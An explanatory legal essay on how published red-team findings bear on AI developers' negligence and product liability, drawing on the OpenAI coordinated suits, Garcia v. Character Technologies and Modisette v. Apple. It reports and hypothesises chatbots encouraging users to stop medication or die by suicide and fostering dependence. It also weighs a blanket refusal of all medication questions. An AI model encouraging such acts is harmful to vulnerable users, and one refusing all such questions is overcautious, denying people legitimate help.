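# Foreseeability and AI Developer Liability When Red-Team Findings Are Public

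## Negligence, product liability and red-team findings explained

When an AI system hurts someone, the injured person can sue its developer, the company that trained and released it. In the United States, such a suit usually rests on negligence (carelessness that causes harm) or product liability (the law of defective goods). Both depend in part on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated harm of this kind. Researchers, government institutes and developers publish a great deal about how AI systems fail, so evidence about whether a harm was foreseeable is often public before anyone is hurt.

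In a hypothetical case, a university lab publishes a paper in March about a popular chatbot. The researchers ran 200 scripted conversations in which a user with epilepsy says, over several messages, that their pills make life dull and that giving them up would be an act of self-respect. In 14 of the conversations, the chatbot agreed and encouraged the user to stop taking them. The developer changes nothing. In November, a man with epilepsy has a very similar conversation with the chatbot, stops taking his pills, has a seizure on the stairs and breaks his back. His lawyers cite the paper at the start of their complaint. The legal question is what the paper proves against the developer.

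### Where foreseeability enters a negligence claim

Negligence law comes mostly from state courts, so its wording varies by state, but the core is consistent. Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) divides the claim into duty, breach, factual and proximate cause, and injury. The plaintiff must prove that the claim is more likely than not true. Foreseeability plays a different role in duty, breach and proximate cause.

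The duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care toward the person harmed, and the judge decides whether it exists. Usually nobody contests it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a company's general duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and concludes that AI developers already have considerable exposure under it. But there are exceptions, and AI cases can resemble them. Choi explains that courts generally find no duty to stop a third party from doing harm unless, for example, the defendant had custody of that person or actively increased the danger. Some courts might also find no duty toward distant victims whom nobody could have had in mind when the developer released the model. If the judge finds no duty, the negligence claim fails, even if the published finding is damning.

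In California, where most of the current suits are, judges consider foreseeability in general terms when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty. Under the state supreme court's decision in *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011), a case about a truck parked beside a freeway, the judge considers whether a category of careless conduct is likely enough to cause a kind of harm, and the jury considers the particular facts. In the epilepsy case, the judge would ask something like whether careless design of a conversational system is likely to injure people who act on what it tells them about their health. The lab's paper helps answer that question, but much less specific evidence would help nearly as much.

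Breach means failing to take the care that the duty requires, and it is ordinarily a question for the jury. Foreseeability becomes a matter of degree at this stage. Jurors weigh how likely the harm looked beforehand and how bad it would be against the burden of preventing it. A specific finding probably matters most here, because it can show that the developer had notice of a particular failure and time to act.

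The weight of a published finding depends on what jurors may expect a developer to know. According to Choi, neither ignorance of a commonly used technique nor conformity with a lax industry excuses a developer. But a reasonable developer need not build in cutting-edge research, especially if practitioners have not yet established it. A preprint from one lab may therefore fall outside what the law expects a developer to know, though the same result would be much harder to dismiss after several replications. Choi also suggests that AI may be better suited to the standard courts apply to doctors, who are liable when they depart from the established customs of their profession. Under that standard, a finding that every developer had read but none had acted on would count for less, unless the industry's practice was obviously unacceptable.

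Under the doctrine of negligence per se, plaintiffs can sometimes prove breach by showing that the defendant violated a safety statute. Of the first eight cases that plaintiffs asked the California courts to coordinate against OpenAI, four include such a claim, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior Court* (2026). All four rely on the state's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. A published red-team finding matters less to breach under this theory, because the statute already sets the standard of conduct.

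Causation has two parts. One is factual cause, which depends on whether the injury would have happened anyway, regardless of whether it was foreseeable. Here, the questions are whether the man would have stopped his tablets without the chatbot and whether the safeguard he says was missing would have changed anything. A court cannot answer either question from the lab's 200 conversations, and a developer that loses on foreseeability may still win on factual cause.

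Proximate cause requires the harm to be closely enough connected to the risk that made the conduct negligent. Juries normally decide this too, though a judge can decide it when no reasonable jury could find the connection. An unforeseeable intervening event, such as a stranger's crime, can break the causal chain. Choi adds that the precise manner of injury does not matter so long as the developer should have foreseen its general nature. On misuse by third parties, van der Merwe and colleagues expect public warnings from AI experts, and the developers' own acknowledgements, to support a finding of foreseeability. They also call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and note that courts sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable would seem unfair. A court may therefore rule against liability even when the injury closely matches a red-team finding.

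Injury is the least discussed element, but it could decide some of the pending cases. Courts most readily compensate bodily harm and property damage. Choi writes that emotional harm alone is often not enough, although the restrictions have loosened. Five of the eight cases in the San Francisco petition concern deaths. The other three plaintiffs survived and allege mainly psychological harm, so they may face the argument that their injuries are not enough, which the bereaved families do not.

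### Product defects, and whether software is a product

Product liability focuses on the product sold rather than the company's conduct. A product can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. This category fits chatbots poorly, since users of a given version mostly get the same model. A design defect is a flaw in the plan that makes every copy unreasonably dangerous. California gives plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect, which its supreme court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). They can show that the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.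 A warning defect, the basis of a failure-to-warn claim, is the lack of an adequate warning about a danger the seller knew or should have known about.

For a warning claim, the date of the lab's paper matters most, because it helps to establish when the developer knew or could have known. For a design claim, the paper's details matter more. If the researchers had tested a rival chatbot on the same 200 conversations and it had never encouraged anyone to stop, the paper would be evidence that a safer design was feasible, as well as evidence of a flaw.

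Product liability differs less from negligence than its label suggests. It is often called strict because the plaintiff need not prove carelessness, but Choi observes that notions of reasonableness now govern most of this law, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of standards that varies considerably by state. Still, a plaintiff with a design-defect claim may be able to win without showing what anyone at the company knew, and in California can shift part of the burden of proof to the maker.

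Product liability applies only if the chatbot counts as a product. If it is a service, the injured person must rely on negligence and on statutes such as consumer protection laws. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that case law on the question was sparse, but that courts had most often held that software is not a product unless it forms part of a physical one. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's site, likewise reports that courts typically view software as a service.

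More recent rulings are less uniform. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) compares two decisions from 2023. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms*, a California court found Facebook as a whole more like a service and dismissed a negligent design claim. In the federal litigation over teenagers' use of social media, a court in the same state declined to classify whole platforms and considered whether each challenged feature was a product. A Florida federal court took a similar approach to an AI chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, treating the app as a product to the extent that the complaint challenged specific design features. This approach favours plaintiffs who can identify the feature that failed, which a good published test often lets them do. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its San Francisco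 filings. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive expressly covers software.

Even if a language model counts as a product, design-defect law is hard to apply to it. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that ordinary software does what a person programmed it to do, whereas nobody can say precisely why a generative model chooses the words it does. If no line of code produced the sentence that encouraged the man to stop his tablets, it is hard to name an alternative design that would have prevented it. This is probably less of an obstacle than it sounds, because developers can change a model's behaviour through further training, filters and instructions without understanding its inner workings, and a plaintiff can propose any of these as the safer design.

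Developers have other defences that do not depend on foreseeability. They may argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. They may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for publishing what others wrote, but Choi reports substantial doubt that it applies, since the system itself generates the output.

### What a published test shows

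Published findings reach the public by several routes, and they differ in what they contain.

- **Red-teaming** is deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. Its typical product is an example: this series of messages produced that dangerous answer. A red team may work for the developer or independently of it, and much of what internal teams find stays private.
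- **System cards** are the documents developers publish with a model to report its tests, known risks and safeguards. They tend to give summary scores on the developer's own test sets, with a few examples. Because the developer wrote the card, it can hardly deny knowing what is in it.
- **Government evaluations** come from bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, sometimes before release and with access that outsiders lack. They have concentrated on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which is some distance from most of the injuries now in court.
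- **Outside research** comes from universities, nonprofits, companies and individuals. It ranges from a screenshot to a controlled experiment, and the developer may or may not have seen it.

A finding from any of these routes may show only that a failure is possible, or it may measure how often the failure happens, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every thousand attempts on average. A red team that makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of seeing that answer at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). If the team publishes the answer, readers cannot tell from it alone whether the failure is common or rare.

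If a developer runs a thousand tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Both figures apply only to conversations like the ones in the test.

The rate of failure in actual use is how often users get into the situation multiplied by how often the model fails once they are in it. The lab in the epilepsy case measured only the second number, at 14 in 200, or 7%. The plaintiffs in the San Francisco cases cite OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If one user in 100,000 raised the subject of stopping medication in a given week, a chatbot of that size would have 7,000 such conversations, and at a 7% failure rate about 490 of them would go wrong. If the researchers instead picked their scripts because they were unusually hard to handle, and the failure rate in ordinary conversations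 is 0.1%, the weekly figure is seven. The paper would be the same in either case, and the developer, with its logs, is far better placed than the lab or the plaintiff to find out which rate applies to its users.

Each element of the claim calls for a different kind of evidence. One convincing demonstration may be enough to show that this kind of harm was foreseeable. Whether the developer was careless in leaving the problem alone depends more on how often it occurs and how severe it is, so a measured rate is more useful for that question. Neither a demonstration nor a rate shows what happened in a particular user's conversation, so the parties also need the transcript.

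A test result holds for the version the researchers tested, and a developer may change a model many times in a year. A test that uses single messages may also be weak evidence of how a model behaves in a conversation that lasts for months. This second limit matters in the cases against OpenAI, where the plaintiffs complain of a memory feature that stored intimate details and a design that kept people talking over many turns.

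The plaintiffs' own use of research shows the difficulty. In the petition, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), their lawyers wrote that ChatGPT "frequently fails to detect or appropriately respond to signs of acute distress", which is a claim about how often it fails. The academic papers in the footnotes to that passage include *Chatbots and Mental Health* (2023), which predates GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the litigation. That paper can help to show that the general danger was known, but it cannot establish a failure rate for a model that did not yet exist. The petition only had to persuade a judge to handle the cases together, and the plaintiffs can offer better evidence later, including anything they obtain from OpenAI's files.

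### The suits against OpenAI

The largest group of American cases is in San Francisco, as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431. A Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) is a California procedure that brings related suits from different counties before one judge. Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, so this is not a class action.

In November 2025, lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs petitioned to coordinate eight cases, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought over the death of a sixteen-year-old. OpenAI supported the petition, but Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in a later case, opposed it. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition and listed twelve cases, including four late additions. San Francisco Superior Court also stayed all twelve until a coordination judge took over, which prevented further challenges to the complaints. The state's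 Judicial Council then ordered the coordination, as the plaintiffs' lawyers announced in Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*.

The group has grown quickly. At a hearing on 24 July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more, and *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that the litigation could last for years. Plaintiffs filed four more private suits in San Francisco on 14 October. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated cases before him, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question. The same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described the families as still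 learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. The court does not yet appear to have set a trial date or ruled on whether OpenAI owed these plaintiffs a duty of care.

Other cases are moving separately. State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, with Florida filing in June 2026 and eight more states in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). California followed in November (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause or dismiss a wrongful death suit in favour of a related case in the San Francisco group. He reasoned partly that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ between users who harm themselves and users who harm others (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful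 death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He was deciding which court should hear the case, not whether OpenAI was liable, but his reasoning suggests that at least one judge will want to know which danger a published finding revealed.

### What a ruling on a motion to dismiss decides

For some time, most of the law on AI developers' liability will consist of rulings made early in a case. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the great majority of viable injury claims settle before judgment, and a final judgment can take years or decades. Courts rule sooner on motions to dismiss, which California's courts call demurrers.

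In a motion to dismiss, a defendant asks the judge to end all or part of a case based on the complaint alone. The judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would allow recovery on those facts. OpenAI filed one in September 2026 in a Florida federal suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (2026), the company argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

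Suppose the man with epilepsy survives such a motion. The judge has held that a developer in the position he describes could be liable. If the complaint says the developer read the lab's paper in March and ignored it, the judge has assumed that is true. Nobody has tested whether anyone at the company read it, whether the 200 conversations were representative, or whether the man would have stopped his tablets anyway. Even if the judge takes formal notice that the paper exists, that does not establish that its results are correct. The case then moves to discovery, where the plaintiff can demand internal test results and emails. The developer can raise the same points again at summary judgment, when the judge looks at the evidence, and then at trial.

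A ruling for the developer can settle more, depending on the judge's reason. If the judge finds the allegations insufficient, the plaintiff can often amend the complaint and try again, perhaps with a more specific finding. If the judge holds that developers owe no duty to people in the plaintiff's position, citing a better study will not help, and the plaintiff's remedy is to appeal. A trial judge's ruling does not bind judges in other cases, though they may find it persuasive. In California, only the Court of Appeal or the state supreme court could give a binding answer on duty.

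## The view that a published finding puts the developer on notice

A company that could not have anticipated a harm is usually not negligent for failing to prevent it. A public demonstration of the danger takes that excuse away. On this view, the epilepsy paper put the chatbot's developer on notice in March, meaning that from then on it knew or should have known of the danger. If it kept offering the same chatbot until November, it cannot call the man's injury unforeseeable.

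The view deserves to be taken seriously partly because it helps courts avoid hindsight bias. After an injury, jurors easily persuade themselves that anyone could have seen it coming. Abungu (2026) notes in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that US courts guard against this by asking what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. A paper that predates the injury is very good evidence of this, because the researchers wrote it without knowing who would be hurt.

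Developers also have unusual control over their products. A carmaker that learns of a bad brake has to recall cars it has already sold, whereas a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change what every user gets, sometimes within a day. It cannot do this with a model that anyone can download. So for eight months the developer in the epilepsy case chose, at least by default, to keep supplying a system with a documented fault, and its users were much less likely than its staff to have read the paper.

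The paper also doesn't have to predict the exact injury to put the developer on notice. Abungu borrows an example from the torts scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The American ruling that comes closest to this view came in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old from Orlando. In April 2023 he began using Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbots that play characters. The app was rated for ages twelve and over until August 2024. He became deeply attached to a chatbot imitating a character from *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after his last exchange with it. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued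 Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both men had worked.

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* The court filed her ruling on 21 May 2025. As the procedure requires, she assumed the complaint's allegations were true.

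According to the complaint, Shazeer and De Freitas developed LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, while at Google. In 2021 they asked to release it to the public, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had raised the concern that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text" such a model produces, because people tend to assume that fluent language comes from someone who means it. The complaint takes that explanation from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google when they wrote it. Google still encouraged the two engineers to stay and keep developing the technology. They left in November 2021 to found Character Technologies and launched the app about a year later. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in May 2023, then licensed its model and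 rehired its founders in a $2.7 billion deal in August 2024.

According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, Garcia also claimed that Google had judged several AI products too dangerous to release under its own brand but encouraged the two men to work on them independently. Google disputed its involvement, and its spokesman said in Insurance Journal's *Teen's Suicide Turns Mother Against Google, AI Chatbot Startup* (2025) that the companies were unrelated and that Google had "never had a role in designing or managing their AI model".

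#### What Google knew

Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, a claim that requires actual knowledge. Constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to a company when a reasonable company would have discovered the danger, is not enough, and neither is proof that the company ignored "red flags". But a plaintiff can prove actual knowledge with circumstantial evidence. Judge Conway cited *Perlman v. Wells Fargo*, in which a bank's own fraud investigator had examined a swindler's accounts and quickly noticed unusual activity. Garcia alleged that internal Google reports had revealed LaMDA's defects and that several employees had researched the dangers of the company's models. The judge held that these allegations, if true, could support a plausible inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

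That inference is generous, because the bank's investigator had looked at the very accounts the swindler was using, whereas the complaint relied on research into LaMDA and Google's other models. Knowing about LaMDA's defects amounts to knowing about Character.AI's only if Character.AI inherited them. Garcia alleged that it had, because the model behind Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google", but she made that allegation "on information and belief", meaning that she believed it but could not yet prove it. She would have needed a good deal of evidence at trial. The judge noted, when considering whether Google had supplied a component of the app, that Google would not have done so if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had already made public.

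#### Whether the defendants owed a duty

Florida law ordinarily imposes no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless the defendant has taken custody and control of that person. Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of her son, and Judge Conway found no authority for her argument that control over the app was a substitute.

The negligence claim survived under a broader rule. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), the state's supreme court held that a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". The defendant must also be in a position to control the risk. Judge Conway found the complaint "replete with allegations" that the defendants were aware of the app's inherent risks. She held that they created a foreseeable risk they could control by releasing the app to the public, so they owed a duty to lessen that risk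 or ensure that sufficient precautions were in place.

The judge cited several passages of the complaint as showing awareness, including those about the Google employees' concerns, which quote *Stochastic Parrots*. She repeated a phrase from the paper when she described the alleged defect, the chatbots' human manner. She wrote that this manner had led Sewell to read too much meaning into their text, even though the characters do not "have accountability for what is said". Garcia's lawyers had used one published paper both to show that the defendants knew of a danger and to explain how that danger led to a death, and the judge accepted both uses at this stage.

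But the ruling supports the notice view less than it first appears to. *Stochastic Parrots* is about language models in general and is not based on red-teaming of LaMDA or Character.AI. Judge Conway also did not hold that publication alone puts a developer on notice. The complaint combined the paper with internal reports, Google's refusal to release LaMDA and the founders' history at Google, and she did not say how much each counted. She also referred to the "Defendants" together, without separating what Google knew from what Character Technologies knew. If Garcia's only evidence had been a preprint from an unconnected university, she would have had more trouble showing awareness. She might still have established a duty, because the rule in *McCain* requires only that the risk be foreseeable.

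Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, reads the ruling more broadly and concludes that internal tests, safety evaluations and independent studies can all serve as evidence of foreseeability. Courts will probably accept them as such, though the judge in this case did not have to decide what an independent study would prove by itself. Sayidali also cautions that Florida sets a low threshold for duty and that courts in other states could decide the same facts differently.

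The judge dismissed only one of Garcia's other claims, the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The failure-to-warn claim went forward because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. The judge responded to the defendants' free-speech argument by saying she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

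### How the case ended

Garcia amended her complaint in July 2025 to add detail on how Google had allegedly helped Character Technologies, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025). That September, she told a Senate subcommittee that the companies "knew exactly what they were doing" (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). She quoted Shazeer's remark on a podcast that he had wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can". A jury might have taken the remark as a sign of how much care the company took, but it does not show that he knew of any particular danger.

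The parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury heard the evidence. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reported that Judge Conway dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, the agreement covered Google, Character Technologies and both founders, and the defendants settled four other families' cases in New York, Colorado and Texas at the same time. The terms were not available. In late February the settlement was still pending while a law firm sought a share of the fees (Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). In October, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) described the suit as settled and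 reported that Character.AI had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer.

The settlement is weak evidence of who would have won, since companies also settle to avoid cost and publicity, and it left the allegations about LaMDA untested. The free-speech group FIRE notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and this case ended before a trial could produce a judgment to appeal. The duty ruling is therefore one federal trial judge's reading of Florida law, and its critics include the law professor Eric Goldman. The bankruptcy suggests why the ruling on Google's knowledge was valuable to plaintiffs. A start-up may be unable to pay a large judgment, so a plaintiff is much better placed if they can also recover damages from the company behind its technology.

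### The case for broad categories of harm

Legal scholars have defended a similar approach to foreseeability, mostly for the harder case in which an AI system injures someone in a way that nobody had demonstrated. Abungu writes about autonomous agents, which carry out long tasks with little or no human supervision. In one example, a hospital relies on an agent to schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that no reasonable company could have foreseen the interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that caused the error.

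Abungu answers that the developer chose to build something unpredictable. Engineers always leave something out when they define a problem. The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the beans come from. Abungu takes this example from Andrew Selbst and colleagues, and calls such decisions "abstraction choices". AI developers make one when they specify an objective and leave the training process to find a way to meet it. The resulting systems perform better than simpler methods such as decision trees, but their makers cannot explain or predict much of what the systems do. Abungu argues that developers who chose better performance over predictability should not escape liability by claiming that they could not predict the system's behavior, and adds that courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to a defendant whose own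 conduct made the evidence hard to obtain.

The proposal that follows has three parts, and it covers only personal injuries caused by autonomous agents, in suits against their developers:

- Where existing law already makes foreseeability easy for injured people to establish, courts should leave it alone.
- At the duty stage, judges should stop asking whether the developer could foresee the particular accident. They should treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (acting against human intentions). Only extraordinary policy reasons, such as national security, should defeat the duty.
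- At the breach and proximate cause stages, juries should go on examining the facts in detail, so that a careful developer can still win.

In the hospital case, the fact that nobody had foreseen this scheduling error would no longer defeat the claim by the patient's family at the outset. The family would still have to show that the developer was careless.

The proposal's effect would vary by state, because states differ widely in how they treat foreseeability at the duty stage. California's judges already consider general categories of conduct and harm, so the proposal would probably do little for the families suing OpenAI. Florida's rule is also broad, and Judge Conway's ruling on duty looks much like what Abungu recommends. The proposal would matter more in New York, where, according to Abungu, courts look closely at the circumstances of each case before recognising a duty.

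The argument from choice is more convincing for some decisions than for others. Abungu answers the objection that opacity is a property of these systems by arguing that developers could reduce it with more careful design and choose not to. But nobody knows how to build a good general-purpose chatbot out of decision trees, so the main alternative for that product is not to build it. Applying the argument there comes close to holding that whoever profits from an unpredictable machine should pay for its accidents, which is a case for strict liability. Developers have more practical options when they decide how long to test a system, which tools an agent may use, or whether to let children use a companion app, and it seems fair to hold them responsible for those choices.

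The torts scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raise another objection. They argue that a duty to prevent injuries regardless of foreseeability is unlikely to make anyone more careful, because people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu responds that foreseeability would still count at the later stages, that injured people would gain better access to a remedy, and that a broad duty may push developers towards more transparent designs. The objection is much weaker where researchers have already published the failure, since the developer can anticipate it. In the epilepsy case, the man's lawyers could cite the paper if the developer claimed that nobody knew, and Abungu's argument if it claimed that such systems are too complicated for anyone to know.

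Abungu also describes two scholars who reach related conclusions by different reasoning. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), observes that some AI failures are fairly predictable, while complex misalignment and malicious misuse are much harder to assess. He suggests that courts hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Maarten Herbosch, in *Liability of AI Agents* (2025), uses economic analysis and concludes that negligence law needs targeted refinements, not an overhaul. In his view, liability remains possible as long as a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm.

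Weil's suggestion concerns proximate cause, while Abungu would change only the duty stage, and this difference could affect who wins. Abungu's broad duty would get the man with epilepsy past the judge, but a jury could still decide that a fall on the stairs was too remote from bad advice about pills. Weil's approach would help him more at that later stage, because the jurors would consider whether the developer should have anticipated that people who stopped their medication might be hurt, and the lab's paper makes that hard to deny.

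### From a known danger to a careless decision

A plaintiff who has shown that the developer knew of a danger still has to show that it should have acted differently. General warnings may help to establish a duty, but they do little to show this. The concern in *Stochastic Parrots* applies to any fluent chatbot, including a carefully designed one. If it proved that Character Technologies was careless, it would prove the same of every company that has released a chatbot since 2021. The epilepsy paper is more useful to jurors because it identifies a particular failure, and the developer could have rerun the 200 scripts to check whether the problem was real.

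Even a specific finding does not settle what the developer should have done about it. Suppose the company in the epilepsy case read the paper in April, confirmed the result and retrained the model, which cut the failures from 14 in 200 to 2 in 200. In November the man is injured after one of the remaining failures. His injury is still foreseeable, arguably more so now that the company has measured the risk itself. Yet a jury could reasonably find that the company took enough care.

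Or suppose the only quick fix was to make the chatbot refuse every question about medication. That would also turn away people who wanted to know what to do about a missed dose. A developer that left the system unchanged for a few months while working on a better fix might also have acted reasonably. The notice view is strongest against a company that did nothing and has no good explanation.

Besides citing general warnings, Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and used chatbots with human mannerisms such as stuttering. Each complaint suggests a precaution the company could have taken. In late 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, so that precaution was evidently possible, although US evidence rules generally prevent a plaintiff from using a later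 fix to prove earlier negligence.

Google's refusal to release LaMDA might have been the plaintiff's best evidence of carelessness, because it suggests that a company familiar with the technology thought it wiser to hold back. But companies are sometimes more cautious than the law requires. The concern recorded in the order was also that users would read too much into the text, which is different from a concern that they would harm themselves.

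Published research would have helped Garcia least in proving factual cause. Sewell's therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. Garcia alleged that the app had caused his decline. To choose between these accounts, jurors would have needed Sewell's medical history, his conversations with the chatbots and some evidence of what the missing safeguards would have changed. The company held much of that evidence. Garcia told the Senate that her lawyers had reviewed her son's final messages but she was not allowed to see them because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets.

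## The view that a documented general risk proves little in a particular case

A developer may report in a general-purpose model's system card that the model sometimes gives unsafe medical advice, agrees with delusions, writes insecure code, helps with scams and responds badly to people in crisis. Most injuries that a chatbot could plausibly contribute to fall into one of these categories. If that were enough to make an injury foreseeable, the foreseeability requirement would exclude almost no injuries, and the developer would in effect be insuring its users against every risk it had identified.

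Suppose the lab in the epilepsy case had never published its paper, and the man's lawyers could cite only the line about unsafe medical advice. That line covers his case, but it covers a wrong insulin dose or a missed tumour equally well. The developer could not have worked out from it which conversations were going wrong, how often, or what to change. A hospital likewise knows that some patients will catch infections there, but that knowledge alone does not make it negligent.

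Defendants can go further by citing a California appeal court's holding that a company owed no duty to prevent a danger it had itself described.

### Modisette v. Apple

On Christmas Eve 2014, the Modisette family had stopped on a Texas highway because of police activity. Garrett Wilhelm, who was using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, while driving, hit their car at highway speed. Five-year-old Moriah Modisette died, and her parents and sister were severely injured.

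The family sued Apple in California and had useful evidence in one of Apple's own patent applications. In December 2008, Apple had applied to patent a "lockout" that would disable functions such as texting while the phone's owner was driving. Fortune (2017) reported that the design relied on a "motion analyzer" and a "scenery analyzer". Apple called texting while driving "a major concern" in the application and, according to Investigate Midwest (2019), doubted that the police could do much to stop it. The patent office granted the patent in April 2014. Five months later, Apple released the iPhone 6 Plus, the model Wilhelm was using, without the lockout.

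The trial judge dismissed the case on a demurrer, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in *Modisette v. Apple Inc.* (2018). The court accepted that the accident was foreseeable but quoted an earlier ruling that "foreseeability is not synonymous with duty; nor is it a substitute".

California law presumes that everyone owes others reasonable care, and courts decide whether to make exceptions by weighing the factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). The court found that foreseeability, moral blame, the certainty of the injuries and the policy of preventing future harm all favoured the Modisettes, but that two other factors outweighed them.

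One consideration was the weak connection between Apple's conduct and the crash. The court contrasted Apple with employers who had failed to control asbestos fibres, which workers carried home to their families on their clothes. Those employers had created the danger, whereas Apple had only made Wilhelm's behaviour possible, as the maker of a map, a radio or a cup of coffee might. The judges wrote, "Nothing that Apple did induced Wilhelm's reckless driving."

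The other consideration was the burden on phone makers and the public. A duty to install the lockout might have stopped people from using phones in cars at all, although California's legislature had chosen to allow hands-free calls and even a single tap or swipe on a mounted phone.

The family's strict product liability claim did not require a duty, but it also failed. The court agreed that the missing lockout was a factual cause of the crash but held that the lockout's absence was not a proximate cause, because Wilhelm had caused the injuries by choosing to take his attention off the road. Investigate Midwest found that, by February 2019, courts had dismissed every similar suit against Apple before trial.

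*Modisette* is useful to AI developers because the judges accepted the company's documented knowledge as true and still ended the case without hearing any evidence. It also carries more weight in California than *Garcia*, because the judge in the ChatGPT cases must follow a published Court of Appeal decision wherever it applies. But the Sixth District decided *Modisette*, and the First District, which San Francisco Superior Court designated to review the ChatGPT cases, is free to disagree with it.

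Plaintiffs can reply that both deciding factors look different for a chatbot. Apple's phone did not urge Wilhelm to make a video call, whereas the families suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT encouraged the people who died. California also makes it a crime to deliberately encourage a suicide. The Modisettes had cited research on compulsive phone use, and Apple conceded for the appeal that smartphones are addictive. That did not help the family, partly because they had not alleged that Apple made the iPhone especially addictive to drivers. The plaintiffs in San Francisco do allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make people dependent on it.

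The precedent therefore seems strongest where a model gave ordinary information to someone who then used it to hurt a stranger. That is closer to OpenAI's position in the Florida State University litigation, where the company denies that it could have known the gunman's plans, Law360 reported. The precedent is weaker where the chatbot's own words allegedly caused the harm.

### The allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

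Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam and amended their complaint that October. No court has yet tested their allegations.

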